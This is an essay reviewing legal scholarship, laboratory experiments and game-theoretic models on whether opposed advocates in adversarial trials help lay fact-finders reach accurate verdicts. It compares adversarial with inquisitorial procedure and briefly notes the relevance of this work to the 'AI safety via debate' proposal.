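# Adversarial Trials and Competitive Debate as Evidence on Whether Opposed Advocates Help Lay Judges Find the Truth

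## What adversarial fact-finding is and how its accuracy can be measured

Adversarial fact-finding is how courts in common-law countries, such as England and the United States, settle disputed questions of fact. Two opposed sides look for evidence, choose what to show and argue about what it means, and someone who took no part in the search decides between them. The people arguing are advocates, meaning that their reward depends on getting one side's position accepted, whether or not it is true. Competitive debate works similarly, with speakers defending a position before a judge who may know less about the subject than they do. Lawyers have disagreed about how well the adversarial method finds the truth since at least the 1820s, when the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote on judicial evidence. The main alternative is the system used in continental Europe, where an official leads the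 inquiry.

### Who investigates, who questions and who decides

In adversarial procedure, the opposing parties find, choose and present the evidence, and a mostly passive fact-finder (a jury, judge or arbitrator) decides the facts. In inquisitorial procedure, a judge or other official directs the investigation and questions the witnesses. Mirjan Damaska's encyclopedia entry *Adversary System* (2002) points out that American lawyers have often used the word "inquisitorial" to evoke the worst features of continental justice before the reforms that followed the French Revolution.

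*Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (Damaska, 1975) compares adversarial and inquisitorial procedure using the example of a driver accused of manslaughter after a fatal crash. In an inquisitorial court, the judge starts with a file, the dossier, which summarises what each potential witness knows. A bystander who saw the crash first tells the story freely, and the judge interrupts only to clear up a point or bring the witness back to the subject. The judge then asks questions, some of them to test whether the bystander is reliable. The prosecution and the defence may ask their own questions afterwards, but by then there is little left to ask. Neither side rehearses the bystander beforehand, and in many continental countries doing so would come close to a crime.

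In an adversarial court, each side prepares its own case, and there is no common file. The bystander, who thinks the car was going too fast, becomes a prosecution witness and has probably already told the story in the prosecutor's office. At trial, the prosecutor draws it out with short, precise questions. The defence lawyer then cross-examines, asking how far away the witness was and how dark it was. The judge can ask a question that plainly needs an answer, but knows little about the case in advance, and a higher court may overturn the result if the judge interferes too much. The jury hears two one-sided accounts in alternation.

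Either court needs a rule for cases that the evidence doesn't settle. The burden of proof determines which side loses such a case, and the standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be for the side with the burden to win. In an American criminal trial, the prosecution has the burden and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In most civil suits, the claimant only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. So jurors in a criminal trial who think the driver probably ran a red light, but who have a reasonable doubt, must acquit, and they have followed the law even if the light was red.

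Real systems mix the two procedures. The German code requires the court itself to gather the evidence it needs to establish the truth. But as Thomas Weigend explains in *Is the Criminal Process About Truth?* (2003), the defendant may stay silent, relatives and doctors may refuse to testify, and the parties may offer evidence that the court can reject only on narrow grounds. The code has also allowed cross-examination since 1877, though according to Damaska's 1975 article nobody used it. Italy moved further toward the adversarial model in 1989. The parties now present the evidence at trial, though the presiding judge can still ask questions and the court can add evidence of its own. The Italian reformers also meant to keep the results of the pretrial investigation from the trial court, but judges have read the exceptions broadly and more and more of the material gets through. In the United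 States, most criminal cases end in a bargain between prosecution and defence and never reach a contested trial.

Weigend warns that a mixed system can combine the faults of the two systems it draws on as easily as their strengths. Mixing also makes comparisons between countries hard to interpret. If Italian courts made fewer mistakes than English ones, that alone would not show whether the cause was the investigation, the questioning or the composition of the court.

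### The claim under test

The best-known modern defence of adversarial procedure comes from Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher. Fuller argued that an official who runs an inquiry needs some idea of what happened to question witnesses usefully, so the official forms a theory early and is then more receptive to evidence that fits it. He described this as a tendency "to judge too swiftly in terms of the familiar". In his view, having two advocates keeps the question open for longer, because the fact-finder doesn't have to lead the inquiry and hears a developed case for each answer before choosing.

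Defenders usually add that a partisan has a stronger motive to search for evidence than a salaried official does. Their full claim is that partisan search and mutual criticism bring out more truth than neutral inquiry. The two parts of this claim are worth separating because one could be true without the other. An advocate might search harder than any magistrate and then show the court only the findings that help their side.

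That possibility troubled Jerome Frank, an American appellate judge. A chapter of his book *Courts on Trial* (1949) contrasts a "fight" theory of trials with a "truth" theory. According to the fight theory, a court learns most when each side fights as hard as it can. Frank agreed that this made some sense, because a partisan may find evidence that a detached inquirer would miss. But a lawyer who is paid to win has a strong incentive to keep out facts that hurt the client, or to make an honest witness look unreliable. Frank proposed a number of reforms to move courts towards the truth theory. *The value of truth*, by the legal theorist Zenon Bankowski (1981), calls Frank's chapter a "slashing attack" on adversarial methods.

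Weigend restates the objection as three conditions that the contest must meet to work. Each side must hold part of the truth, each must want it to come out, and both must have an equal chance of persuading the fact-finder. In the driving case, all three can fail at once. If the driver was drunk and speeding, the defence has no part of the truth to add, and its best course is to confuse matters. Keith Findley, who co-directed an organisation that works to free wrongly convicted prisoners, concentrates on equality in *Adversarial Inquisitions* (2012). He argues that poor defendants in the United States have so little money for investigation that a real contest seldom takes place. This criticism concerns the conditions under which Americans run the procedure, so a defender of Fuller could accept all of it and ask for better-funded defence lawyers.

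Inquisitorial systems can also fall short of the truth. An official who wants the truth still has to get it from people who would rather not give it, and Weigend thinks that a modern inquisitorial court, which may not use force, often ends up with much the same half-truth as an adversarial one. The official may also do less than the theory requires. The barrister Leslie Thomas (2023), in *Which is better*, cites the legal scholar Jacqueline Hodgson's research on France, where the prosecutors who supervised police investigations mostly stayed in their offices and reviewed the file afterwards, while handling tens of cases at a time. Hodgson's fieldwork is more than twenty years old and covers one country, but it is a reason to compare adversarial practice with inquisitorial practice rather than with an ideal investigator.

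Much of this argument has relied on professional experience. Walpin (2003), a New York litigator, adapts Churchill's remark about democracy to call the adversarial system perhaps the worst form of procedure except for all the others, basing this view on logic and years in court. Such experience has some value as evidence, but trial lawyers seldom learn which verdicts were right.

The same claim has turned up in research on artificial intelligence. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) addressed the problem that an AI system may give answers too complicated for a person to check. They proposed AI debate, a method in which two AI systems argue before a human or weaker AI judge, whose verdict is used to supervise or train them. Both systems see a question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge picks the system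 that gave the most true and useful information; one system's gain is the other's loss. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which the researchers thought had to be tested by experiment. They pointed to courts because experts there already explain technical matters to judges and juries who know nothing of the field, and they thought that learning when legal argument reaches the truth, and when it fails, would help people design debates between machines. They considered the analogy useful but noted differences, including that their debaters may choose which answer to defend.

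### What courts want besides accuracy

Courts can sacrifice accuracy on purpose. American judges sometimes exclude reliable evidence because the police obtained it through an unlawful search, and Findley describes this as a loss that the law knowingly accepts to protect privacy. German law makes a similar trade when it lets doctors refuse to testify about their patients. Monroe Freedman, a scholar of legal ethics, goes further than Findley and holds that an essential function of the adversary system is to maintain a free society built around individual rights. For someone who agrees, evidence that another procedure finds more facts would not settle which procedure to use.

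Another aim is to end the dispute. According to *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker argued in the 1970s that legal procedure serves both to establish the facts and to give justice to the people in dispute. If the goal is a decision that both sides will accept, it makes sense to let them control the case, even to the point of agreeing to leave some facts out. People may therefore be satisfied with a procedure that makes more errors than the alternative. Surveys can measure whether litigants found their trial fair, but not whether it established the facts correctly.

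The most important trade-off is between false convictions and false acquittals. A high standard of proof protects innocent defendants but also lets more of the guilty go free. Suppose 1,000 people stand trial and 800 of them are guilty. A court with a low barrier to conviction convicts 760 of the guilty and 20 of the innocent, for a total of 60 errors. A court with a high barrier convicts 640 of the guilty and 5 of the innocent, for a total of 165. The second court is much less accurate, but many people would still choose it. Defenders of the adversary system generally do, and *Adversary System* observes that they often deny that protecting the innocent conflicts with accuracy. The second court would look better than the first in a study that reported only false convictions, and worse in one that reported only total errors.

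Not every departure from the truth is justified in this way. Findley distinguishes rules that deliberately give up some accuracy to protect a right from features such as surprise evidence at trial and the coaching of witnesses, which also obscure the facts but weren't adopted to protect any right. It is therefore fair to ask what benefit a procedure provides when it makes fact-finding less accurate.

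### The missing answer key

Before we can measure a fact-finder's accuracy, we have to say what it should be accurate about. In the driving case, Damaska distinguishes external facts (the car's speed, the traffic signal, who was at the wheel) from internal ones, such as what the driver knew and intended. A further question is whether the driver fell short of the care the law demands. The car's speed has a true value even if nobody recorded it, but a judgement about proper care can be right or wrong only within a particular body of law. Most verdicts combine all of these in one word, and juries do not normally explain their reasoning.

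The larger difficulty is that trials rarely come with ground truth, meaning a correct answer known independently of the procedure being tested. The trial is usually the most thorough inquiry anyone has made into the event, and if a better record existed, the parties would have fought over it in court. Public statistics do not solve this problem. Thomas discusses a report by Richard Lomax for the charity Toynbee Hall, which counts higher conviction rates among the merits of inquisitorial trials. A high rate could mean that prosecutors bring only strong cases, as Lomax believes, or that courts convict too readily, and the rate alone cannot distinguish between the two.

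Even a careful experiment can fail to measure accuracy. In 1972 Thibaut, Walker and their colleague Lind gave students a case about a tavern brawl and asked whether the accused had acted in lawful self-defence. The case consisted of fifty short statements of fact, half favouring each side. Some students heard them from two people, one for the prosecution and one for the defence, while others heard all fifty from one person. The researchers had led half of the students to expect guilt. Among these, the ones who listened to a single presenter convicted more often. Among the rest, the manner of presentation made no significant difference. Damaska noticed that nobody had established whether the accused's use of force was lawful, so the students who followed their expectation may have been right, and the result supports Fuller less than it seems to. The experiment also represented inquisitorial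 procedure poorly, because the students only listened, whereas an inquisitorial judge's main role is to ask questions. The experiment does support the narrower conclusion that, in a close case, hearing the two sides from separate speakers weakens the effect of a prior expectation of guilt.

Damaska suggested a better test. The experimenter films a staged crime, lists every fact a viewer could observe, and shows the film to people who then serve as witnesses. In one condition, rival lawyers question the witnesses before a passive judge, and in the other, the judge questions them. The experimenter checks each judge's findings against the list. Such designs are one of four main substitutes for ground truth in research on trials. The four have different weaknesses, so a result that appears under several of them deserves more confidence than a result that appears under only one.

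| Substitute | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tasks with known answers | The experimenter can mark every decision right or wrong | Volunteers with little at stake stand in for the parties, lawyers and jurors |
| Agreement between independent deciders, such as a judge and a jury on the same case | It can cover large numbers of real trials | Two deciders who saw the same misleading evidence can agree and both be wrong |
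| Random assignment of lawyers | Chance decides who gets which lawyer, so the strength of the case does not distort the comparison | It can show that lawyers change outcomes without showing which outcomes were correct |
| Later exonerations | New evidence, such as a DNA test, comes close to ground truth in a real case | They expose only false convictions, and those cleared by DNA alone had, as Findley notes, almost all been convicted of rape or murder |

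## How opposed lawyers gather and present evidence

Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, tested in the laboratory whether partisans search harder than neutral investigators and whether two partisans together give the court more of the truth. They gave 104 first-year law students a criminal case to investigate, then recorded how much evidence each student sought and what each one passed on. The case closely resembled the 1972 tavern brawl, and the issue was again self-defence. Two friends, Adams and Zemp, who have been gambling heavily together, meet in a tavern to talk. Zemp knocks Adams to the floor and throws something, and Adams stabs Zemp in the stomach with a piece of glass.

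### Who searches harder

Each student sat alone in a cubicle and believed that another student was acting as the opposing lawyer. The students investigated by using points to buy facts from the experimenter over five rounds. Each new fact cost more than the last, much as a distant witness costs a lawyer more than a nearby one, and the students believed that their leftover points would affect their pay. They then chose which facts to send to the judge. Eight law students had rated beforehand how far each fact favoured Adams or Zemp, so the researchers could tell when a student withheld unfavourable facts.

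Half of the students were partisans, who each represented one side and whose pay depended partly on the verdict. The other half were neutral investigators, whose pay did not depend on the verdict. The researchers told them to help the judge reach "as fair and accurate a decision as possible". The researchers also varied whether students believed the opposing lawyer was partisan or neutral, and whether 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the facts they bought favoured their side.

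Partisans bought significantly more facts than neutral investigators only when 25 per cent of the facts favoured their side, averaging about 26 facts against 20. When half or more of the facts were favourable, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Lind and colleagues argue that a neutral investigator can stop once confident about what happened, whereas a partisan stops once there is enough material to win, which happens early when the case is good.

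In *Procedural Justice*, their review of the book in which Thibaut and Walker collected these experiments, Diamond and Zeisel doubt that even the losing side's extra effort would occur outside the laboratory. Each student had only one case, but a civil lawyer or an overworked public defender has many and, when one starts badly, may seek a settlement or plea bargain and give the time to a more promising client. Diamond and Zeisel suggest an experiment in which each participant handles a series of cases with different chances of success. The objection is serious because the extra searching is the study's best evidence for adversarial investigation, and it came from people who had no other clients.

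### What reaches the judge

Partisans sent the judge almost nothing that hurt their client. The researchers scored each presentation on an index where 0 meant the student passed on favourable and unfavourable facts in the proportions found, and 1 meant the selection was as one-sided as possible. Group averages ranged from 0.81 to 0.97 for partisans and from 0.01 to 0.15 for neutral investigators.

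Partisans were slightly less one-sided when they believed their opponent was also a partisan, with an index of about 0.85 rather than 0.95. Lind and colleagues suspected that wishful thinking led students who badly wanted to beat a rival to misread some damaging facts as helpful and send them by mistake. Diamond and Zeisel suggest that the students may have disclosed these facts deliberately. A lawyer who expects the other side to reveal a damaging fact may do better to reveal it first, as defence lawyers do when they ask their own clients about earlier convictions. If they are right, facing an opponent gives lawyers less reason to conceal damaging facts, as defenders of the adversary system would hope, though the effect here was small.

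The researchers later matched the students into pairs to find out what a judge would receive from both lawyers together. Every kind of pair presented between 18 and 20 different facts on average, with no reliable difference between opposed partisans and neutral investigators. The losing side's harder search therefore did not give the judge more facts. A partisan with a weak case and a partisan opponent bought about 27 facts, but had no use for most of them.

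Damaska thinks that in practice inquisitorial courts probably receive somewhat more information than adversarial courts. In an adversarial trial, the parties can agree to leave out a relevant fact, they are reluctant to share what they find, and the rules of evidence exclude more of the useful material. An official investigator normally gives the court everything. Damaska adds that the larger amount of information could still be less reliable, so counting facts would not settle which court is better informed.

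The pairs did differ in the balance of the evidence. In the table below, the first figure in the middle column is the share favouring the partisan's client.

| Balance of facts discovered | Presented by two neutral investigators | Presented by one partisan and one neutral investigator | Presented by two opposed partisans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | About 50–50 | 60–40 | About 50–50 |
| 25–75 | 25–75 | About 33–67 | About 36–64 |
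| 75–25 | Same as 25–75, reversed | 88–12 | Same as 25–75, reversed |

Neutral investigators presented evidence in about the same balance as they had found it. When a single partisan faced a neutral investigator, the balance shifted roughly ten percentage points in the partisan's favor, whatever the facts were. Lind and colleagues compare this arrangement to German criminal courts. When two partisans opposed each other, an even case still looked even, but a lopsided one looked closer than it was.

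Selective presentation alone cannot explain that last result. If both partisans each bought 20 facts, a quarter of them favouring one side, and sent only the helpful ones, one lawyer would send 5 facts and the other 15, so the judge would still see a 25–75 split. But partisans who expected a partisan opponent bought an average of 27.5 facts when their case was weak and 17 when it was strong. The weaker side would then send about 7 facts (a quarter of 27.5) and the stronger side about 13 (three-quarters of 17). The judge would see a split of roughly 35–65, very close to what the researchers observed.

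These figures suggest that the losing side's diligence, which Lind and colleagues credit for the shift, was only part of the cause. If the stronger side had bought 22 facts, the average for neutral investigators, the split would have been about 29–71. The rest of the shift came from the stronger side stopping early, a tendency that was not statistically significant when the researchers tested it separately.

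### When the shift helps and when it misleads

Whether the shift helps a judge depends on how the evidence found so far compares with all the evidence that exists. Suppose that twenty people saw a car crash and that they divide evenly on whether the driver was speeding. The police happen to speak to eight of them, and six say that the driver was. The 25–75 split is a sampling error, and neutral investigators who stop there present it to the court uncorrected. If opposed partisans shift the split to 36–64, the court sees evidence closer to the even division among all twenty witnesses.

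Now suppose that fifteen of the twenty witnesses thought the driver was speeding. Then the police sample was accurate, and the same shift makes a weak defence look stronger than it is. Lind and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote. With the figures from their experiment, 36 per cent is closer to the truth than 25 per cent whenever the weaker side's real share of the evidence is above about 30 per cent.

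The value of the shift therefore depends on which cases come to court and how well someone has already investigated them. If most disputes are close and the first evidence is thin, a lopsided start will often be a fluke that the shift can help correct. If the first investigation was thorough, a lopsided result is more likely to be real, and the shift will mostly mislead. The experiment could not show which situation is more common. Its facts arrived in the same proportions however long a student kept buying them, so there was no sampling error for a longer search to correct.

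*Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) reaches a compatible conclusion with a mathematical model. In the model, an adversarial court estimates the truth from the most favourable piece of evidence each party produces, while an inquisitorial court uses the average of a neutral sample. The parties know more, the inquisitorial official is neutral, and neither method is always better. Relying on extremes can go wrong when one piece of evidence is far from the rest. For example, if five witnesses put a car's speed at 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 kilometres an hour, the average and the midpoint between the extremes are both 60. If the last witness says 120 instead, the average rises to 68 but the midpoint rises to 80.

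A legal system may also want some distortion, for example to protect defendants. Opposed partisans don't reliably provide it, because the shift favours whichever side is behind, which can be the prosecution. In the experiment, a partisan defence lawyer facing a neutral prosecutor would have given the defendant a steadier advantage.

### A judge who already expects guilt

The fact-buying experiment ended when the evidence reached the judge. In their 1972 study, Thibaut, Walker and Lind examined the next stage and found that opposed presenters weakened the effect of an expectation of guilt. The researchers had created that expectation by reading the students a series of cases in which similar conduct usually turned out to be unlawful. The difference between one presenter and two was largest partway through, when these students had heard a single presenter give only the facts that pointed to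 guilt.

Diamond and Zeisel suggest that listeners discount what prosecutors say because they expect them to be one-sided. Listeners may assume that a single presenter is balanced and listen less critically. If so, the protection came from suspicion of advocates, and it could appear even if the advocates added nothing to the evidence. In the same experiment, whoever spoke last had more influence on the verdict, so irrelevant features of the trial still affected students who heard opposed presentations.

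Damaska questions whether this experiment was about evidence. Nobody testified, and the students were given no reason to doubt any of the fifty statements. They took the facts as settled and decided whether the law excused the stabbing, which is closer to listening to closing speeches than to working out what happened. Continental courts also hear opposed closing speeches, so the result does not distinguish their procedure from the Anglo-American one.

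The case was also unusual because the statements were evenly balanced, so any small influence could decide the verdict. Damaska thinks the difference might have disappeared if the researchers had told the students to convict only when guilt was beyond reasonable doubt. If he is right, the protection applies mainly when someone sums up facts that are no longer in dispute.

### How a partisan interview changes testimony

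In both experiments, lawyers could show or hide facts but not change them. However, a lawyer who interviews a witness before the trial can alter what the witness later says. Sheppard and Vidmar (1980), in *Adversary Pretrial Procedures and Testimonial Evidence*, tested this in two studies with psychology undergraduates. In each study, just over fifty students watched a film of a fight. Another student, playing either a partisan or a neutral lawyer, then interviewed each of them. A week after seeing the film, the witnesses testified about the fight.

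In both studies, witnesses shaded their testimony towards the client of the partisan lawyer who had interviewed them. Sheppard and Vidmar found that the effect depended on the lawyer's Machiavellianism, a personality trait that showed up as aggressiveness in the interview. Partisans low in the trait often drew testimony that damaged their own client. The shaded testimony also influenced how people who knew nothing about the interviews saw the facts and whom they held responsible for the fight.

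Damaska had described the likely mechanism five years earlier. A witness senses which answer the lawyer hopes for and fills gaps in memory to fit, often without noticing. By the trial, the additions feel like part of the original memory. This is harder for a court to deal with than selective presentation. A judge who knows that a lawyer is showing only the helpful facts can allow for it, and the other lawyer can supply the missing ones, but neither can easily recover what a sincere witness remembered before the interview.

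Sheppard and Vidmar thought their results understated the bias, since trained lawyers should be more persuasive than students. They also accepted that real procedures may have safeguards the simulation lacked. Cross-examination might expose some of the bias, as might a statement the witness gave the police before meeting any lawyer. The studies show that a single partisan interview can bias testimony, but they don't show how much of the bias survives a full trial.

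### The case for German procedure

If partisan interviews damage testimony, one remedy is to let lawyers argue but have someone else question the witnesses. The legal historian John Langbein made the best-known case for this arrangement in a 1985 article on German civil procedure. In German civil cases, lawyers still put forward claims, propose witnesses and argue for their clients, but the judge gathers the evidence and does most of the questioning, so witnesses tell their story to someone with no stake in the answer. Langbein argued that this avoids the worst of American practice, such as coaching witnesses, while keeping the benefits of partisan argument.

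Langbein's proposal also shows how much the Thibaut and Walker experiments left out. Diamond and Zeisel object that the inquisitorial condition was sometimes a parody of European courts, as when a judge learned about the case only by questioning the parties and alone decided when to stop. In real European courts, they write, lawyers suggest most of the evidence and oppose each other openly. American judges sometimes take firm control of a trial. A laboratory result favoring one extreme over the other therefore reveals little about Langbein's proposal, which lies between them. Diamond and Zeisel think the best arrangement may also lie there.

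Ronald Allen and colleagues replied to Langbein in 1988 with what they called a plea for more details and fewer generalities. Murray notes in *A Comparative Law Experiment* that they stressed the difficulty of comparing the efficiency, accuracy or fairness of the two systems. Langbein may be right about the incentives of judges and lawyers, but he gave no count of right and wrong judgments in the two countries. Differences in law and legal culture would have made even such a count hard to interpret.

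Murray tried to remove those differences by having a Harvard Law School seminar try the same simulated case twice in 1997, once under American and once under German rules of procedure. American law governed liability both times. In the case, a passenger with a broken vertebra was suing a driver over a collision at a junction with a stop sign. The same students played the witnesses and decided the facts in both trials, but different students acted as lawyers. The lawyers in the American-style trial began with a full file of witness statements and medical reports. Those in the German-style trial had only their own client's materials and public records such as the police report.

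Murray says that one simple case cannot establish an advantage for either system. Another weakness of the design was that the fact-finders had already heard the case once before the second trial. The seminar is more useful as a model for a larger experiment, which would need many different cases and new fact-finders for each trial.

Even a large and careful experiment might not settle the argument. Damaska suggests that continental and common-law courts may be looking for slightly different things. Continental judges apply precise written rules, so they need a limited set of facts and can aim for exactness. Common-law courts try to reach a just result in each case, where facts and values are harder to separate and a clash of viewpoints makes more sense. Damaska admits that this difference affects his own proposed filmed-crime experiment. Marking findings against a list of observable facts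 suits the continental idea of truth, just as Thibaut, Walker and Lind's definition of bias suited the common-law one.

### When one side is hiding the decisive fact

A later group of experiments came closer to measuring accuracy by building disputes that one party deserved to win. Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker, Vyborna and Dusek reported the first results in 2000. They called the deserving party Mr Right and the other Mr Wrong, and a referee decided between them. In the adversarial version, the parties controlled all the evidence and the referee stayed passive until the decision. In the inquisitorial version, the referee ran the inquiry and the parties were little more than interested witnesses. Mr Wrong always knew a hidden fact that would discredit his case.

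When only Mr Wrong knew about the hidden fact, the inquisitorial procedure revealed it more often and led to more accurate decisions than the adversarial procedure. But when Mr Right had a clue about what Mr Wrong was hiding, the adversarial procedure did better on both measures.

The reason probably lies in who could ask questions and who knew what to ask. Suppose a driver was reading a text message just before a crash and has told nobody. In an adversarial hearing, the injured person has no reason to ask about the phone, the driver has no reason to mention it, and the referee has to stay silent. The referee in an inquisitorial hearing can explore, and has no interest in avoiding the subject. But if the injured person has a hint, such as a remark by a passenger, they know what to ask about and have more to gain from a full answer than any referee does. In the inquisitorial hearing, that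 hint may go unused, because the injured person only answers questions and the referee may never ask the right one.

This makes the rules on disclosure before trial very important. Making the parties exchange documents gives each side clues about what the other would prefer to hide, which creates the conditions in which adversarial questioning did well. Without such a rule, or when the parties can't afford to use it, a trial is more like the version of the experiment in which adversarial questioning did worse. An inquisitorial court might also improve if its judge began by asking each party what the other could be concealing, but the experiments compared pure forms of the two procedures and did not test this.

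In some cases the hidden fact never came out, and the referee had to decide without it. In *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, Block and Parker (2000) used these cases to test economist Hyun Song Shin's model, which predicted that adversarial deciders would make better inferences than inquisitorial ones when one party was better informed. The referees did not reason as the model assumed. In the final version of the work, *Decision making in the absence of successful fact finding*, Block and Parker (2004) found that the inquisitorial referees were more accurate when nothing decisive had emerged.

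Adversarial referees were also more inclined to divide the money equally between the parties. An equal split gives half the stake to the wrong person when one party should win outright, though it may feel fair to someone who has heard two confident, contradictory stories. It is unclear what the same referees would do in a criminal trial, where a jury must either convict or acquit.

### Which procedure people trust

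People's preferences between the two procedures do not match these accuracy results. In the experiments that Diamond and Zeisel reviewed, students preferred the adversarial version of a simulated trial whether they took part or only watched. Students in France and Germany also chose it over the inquisitorial alternatives, which impressed the reviewers because neither country uses it. However, they warned that college students may be less willing than other adults to hand control to an official. Having two lawyers, having a lawyer on their own side and being able to choose that lawyer each raised participants' satisfaction by about the same amount, though none of these features necessarily makes the verdict more accurate.

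In *The Truth-Justice Tradeoff*, Sevier (2014) asked people about truth and justice separately. They thought the adversarial system produced more justice but less truth than the inquisitorial system, in both civil and criminal disputes. In another study, Sevier varied the outcome of the dispute. The outcome strongly affected how much truth and justice people thought the adversarial system had provided, but it did not affect their view of the inquisitorial system. Litigation costs are a separate issue from accuracy and public confidence. In a game with 234 participants in Lausanne, giving more weight to the judge's own inquiries reduced spending on litigation. It also tended to make potential defendants more careful to avoid harm, although this effect was not always statistically significant.

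## Models of when opposed interests reveal the truth

Economists have used game theory to work out when a court will learn the truth from two advocates who want opposite verdicts. In their models, each advocate chooses what to say, and a decider then rules. The predicted outcome is an equilibrium, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own choices. Depending on the assumptions, the court ends up anywhere between always right and no better than a coin toss. Much of that difference comes from whether the advocates can only hide evidence, can also distort it at a cost, or can say anything at no cost.

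### Evidence that can be hidden but not faked

Adversarial procedure works best with verifiable evidence, which an advocate can withhold but not fake. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) asked whether competition brings out all such evidence. Suppose a driver has injured a cyclist and a court must set the damages. The cyclist's loss is £10,000, £20,000 or £30,000, and both sides know the amount and hold the bills that prove it. The cyclist wants a high award and the driver wants a low one.

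A shrewd court could work out the cyclist's true loss without the driver. It would assume the smallest loss that fits the cyclist's evidence, so a cyclist who showed nothing would be awarded £10,000. A cyclist who had lost £20,000 or £30,000 would therefore produce the bills. One who had lost £10,000 would gain nothing by producing them, but the court would already have assumed the right amount. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that competition may be unnecessary when the decision-maker is this sophisticated and knows both the possible facts and what the party wants.

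Now suppose the court is naive. It accepts whatever anyone proves, never wonders why a party is silent, and awards £20,000 if it sees no bills. A cyclist who lost £10,000 and faced no opponent would keep quiet and collect double. But if the driver is in court too, the driver will produce the bills. If the loss was £30,000, the cyclist will produce them. The court therefore gets every award right, even though it doesn't understand the parties' motives.

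The same reasoning covers any number of possible losses. An award that differs from the true loss is either too high or too low, so one side would rather have the true figure. That side knows the figure and can prove it at no cost, and the court will follow the proof. No wrong award can therefore last in equilibrium. The argument needs all of the following to hold:

- For every wrong decision the court might make, some party prefers the correct one.
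- That party knows the truth.
- That party can prove all of it, including the parts that concern the opponent.
- Nobody can fake evidence.
- The correct decision is worth more to the party than the proof costs.
- The court recognises proof when it sees it.

Opposed sides do not always meet the first condition. Two firms fighting over who owns a patent may both know the patent is invalid, and neither will mention it. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition is not generally enough to protect an unsophisticated decider, and that in some settings the decider must also be sceptical.

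Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, give an example in which competition reduces the information people get. Two companies each sell a drug that works well for one patient in five. Half of the patients buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if the better drug is more likely than not to work for them. Each company can publish a test that tells every patient whether its own drug would work, or publish nothing. If neither publishes, each sells to 25 per cent of patients. If only one publishes, its share falls to 20 per cent and its rival's rises to 40, because patients in the first group switch to the rival's drug when they learn that the tested one won't work for them. If both publish, each gets 34 per cent. Each company therefore sells more by publishing nothing, whatever its rival does, and patients learn nothing. If the companies colluded to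 maximise their total sales, they would publish both tests.

The problem arises because each company can reveal facts only about its own product. Gentzkow and Kamenica show that if the companies could test each other's drugs, full revelation (an outcome in which the decider learns everything relevant that the advocates know) would be an equilibrium. Most lawsuits are closer to this second case, since each side can investigate the other. But a party that cannot get its opponent's documents is closer to the first, which is another reason disclosure before trial matters. Taking turns to speak can also keep facts hidden, because each party may withhold a helpful fact to avoid provoking the other into revealing something worse.

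When one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, it is harder for both to stay silent. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2022) studies advocates who choose which tests to commission before knowing the results, which go straight to the decider. Either side could order a test that settles the question, so neither will accept less than it would get from that test. If the decider stays in doubt, at least one side can usually do better by ordering a more revealing test. In nearly all such games, every equilibrium reveals the truth. The result can fail when each side has only a very limited choice of tests. It also assumes that nobody can withhold a report, whereas a lawyer who dislikes an expert's findings can often hire another expert.

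*Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2011) adds a fixed cost of testifying. Suppose the court expects a loss of £20,000 on average and proving the true figure costs £2,000. The cyclist will testify only if the loss is at least £22,000, and the driver only if it is £18,000 or less. Between those figures, both stay silent and the court awards £20,000, which is wrong by up to £2,000. In the inquisitorial version, the arbiter decides whether to order testimony without knowing whether the case is unusual. An arbiter who cares a great deal about accuracy always orders one party to testify and is always right, while one who cares very little never orders testimony. The adversarial version does better for arbiters between these extremes, because the parties spend money only when the average would be badly wrong.

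### Advocates who may not know the truth

In Milgrom and Roberts's model, the advocates know everything, so a court can draw a firm conclusion from silence. But real parties may be silent because they have found nothing. In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Shin (1997) compared an arbitrator who hears two interested parties with one who investigates alone. Shin found the adversarial procedure strictly superior, even when the investigating arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties.

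A simplified example shows where an advantage can come from. Either the claimant or the defendant is in the right, with equal probability. A claimant who is in the right holds proof with probability *q*₁, and a defendant who is in the right holds proof with probability *q*₂. Neither side can prove a false claim. The court rules for whichever side presents proof, so the only difficulty is how to rule when neither does.

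Suppose that a claimant who deserves to win has proof with probability *q*₁ = 0.8, and a defendant who deserves to win has proof with probability *q*₂ = 0.4. A claimant who deserved to win would probably have shown proof, so a claimant who shows none is probably in the wrong. If the court rules against the claimant whenever the claimant shows no proof, it is correct in the half of all cases where the defendant deserves to win, and in 80 per cent of the rest, for a total of 90 per cent. In general, a court that rules against the better-informed party when that party shows no proof is right with probability 1/2 + max(*q*₁, *q*₂)/2.

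A neutral investigator with the average chance of finding proof succeeds 60 per cent of the time and otherwise has to guess, so the investigator is right with probability 1/2 + (*q*₁ + *q*₂)/4, or 80 per cent. The investigator finds proof as often as the advocates do, but a search is equally likely to fail whichever side is right, so a failed search is not evidence for either side.

| Procedure | Correct when the claimant deserves to win | Correct when the defendant deserves to win | Correct overall |
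|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates; court rules against the claimant on silence | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| Advocates; court tosses a coin on silence | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Advocates; court rules against the defendant on silence | 100% | 40% | 70% |
| Neutral investigator; coin toss if the search fails | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The advantage disappears if the court tosses a coin when the parties are silent, and becomes a disadvantage if the court is mistaken about which side is better informed. So the court needs to know something about the parties, even though it doesn't need to know the facts in dispute. Block and Parker's adversarial referees tended to divide the money equally, which is close to tossing a coin.

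The rule for silence is a burden of proof, and the example places it on the side more likely to have evidence. In a criminal trial after a thorough police investigation, that side is the prosecution, so the same rule serves accuracy and protects the innocent. If the defendant is the one who knows what happened, accuracy alone would favour convicting on silence. Criminal courts refuse to do this, and so give up part of the advantage in the model.

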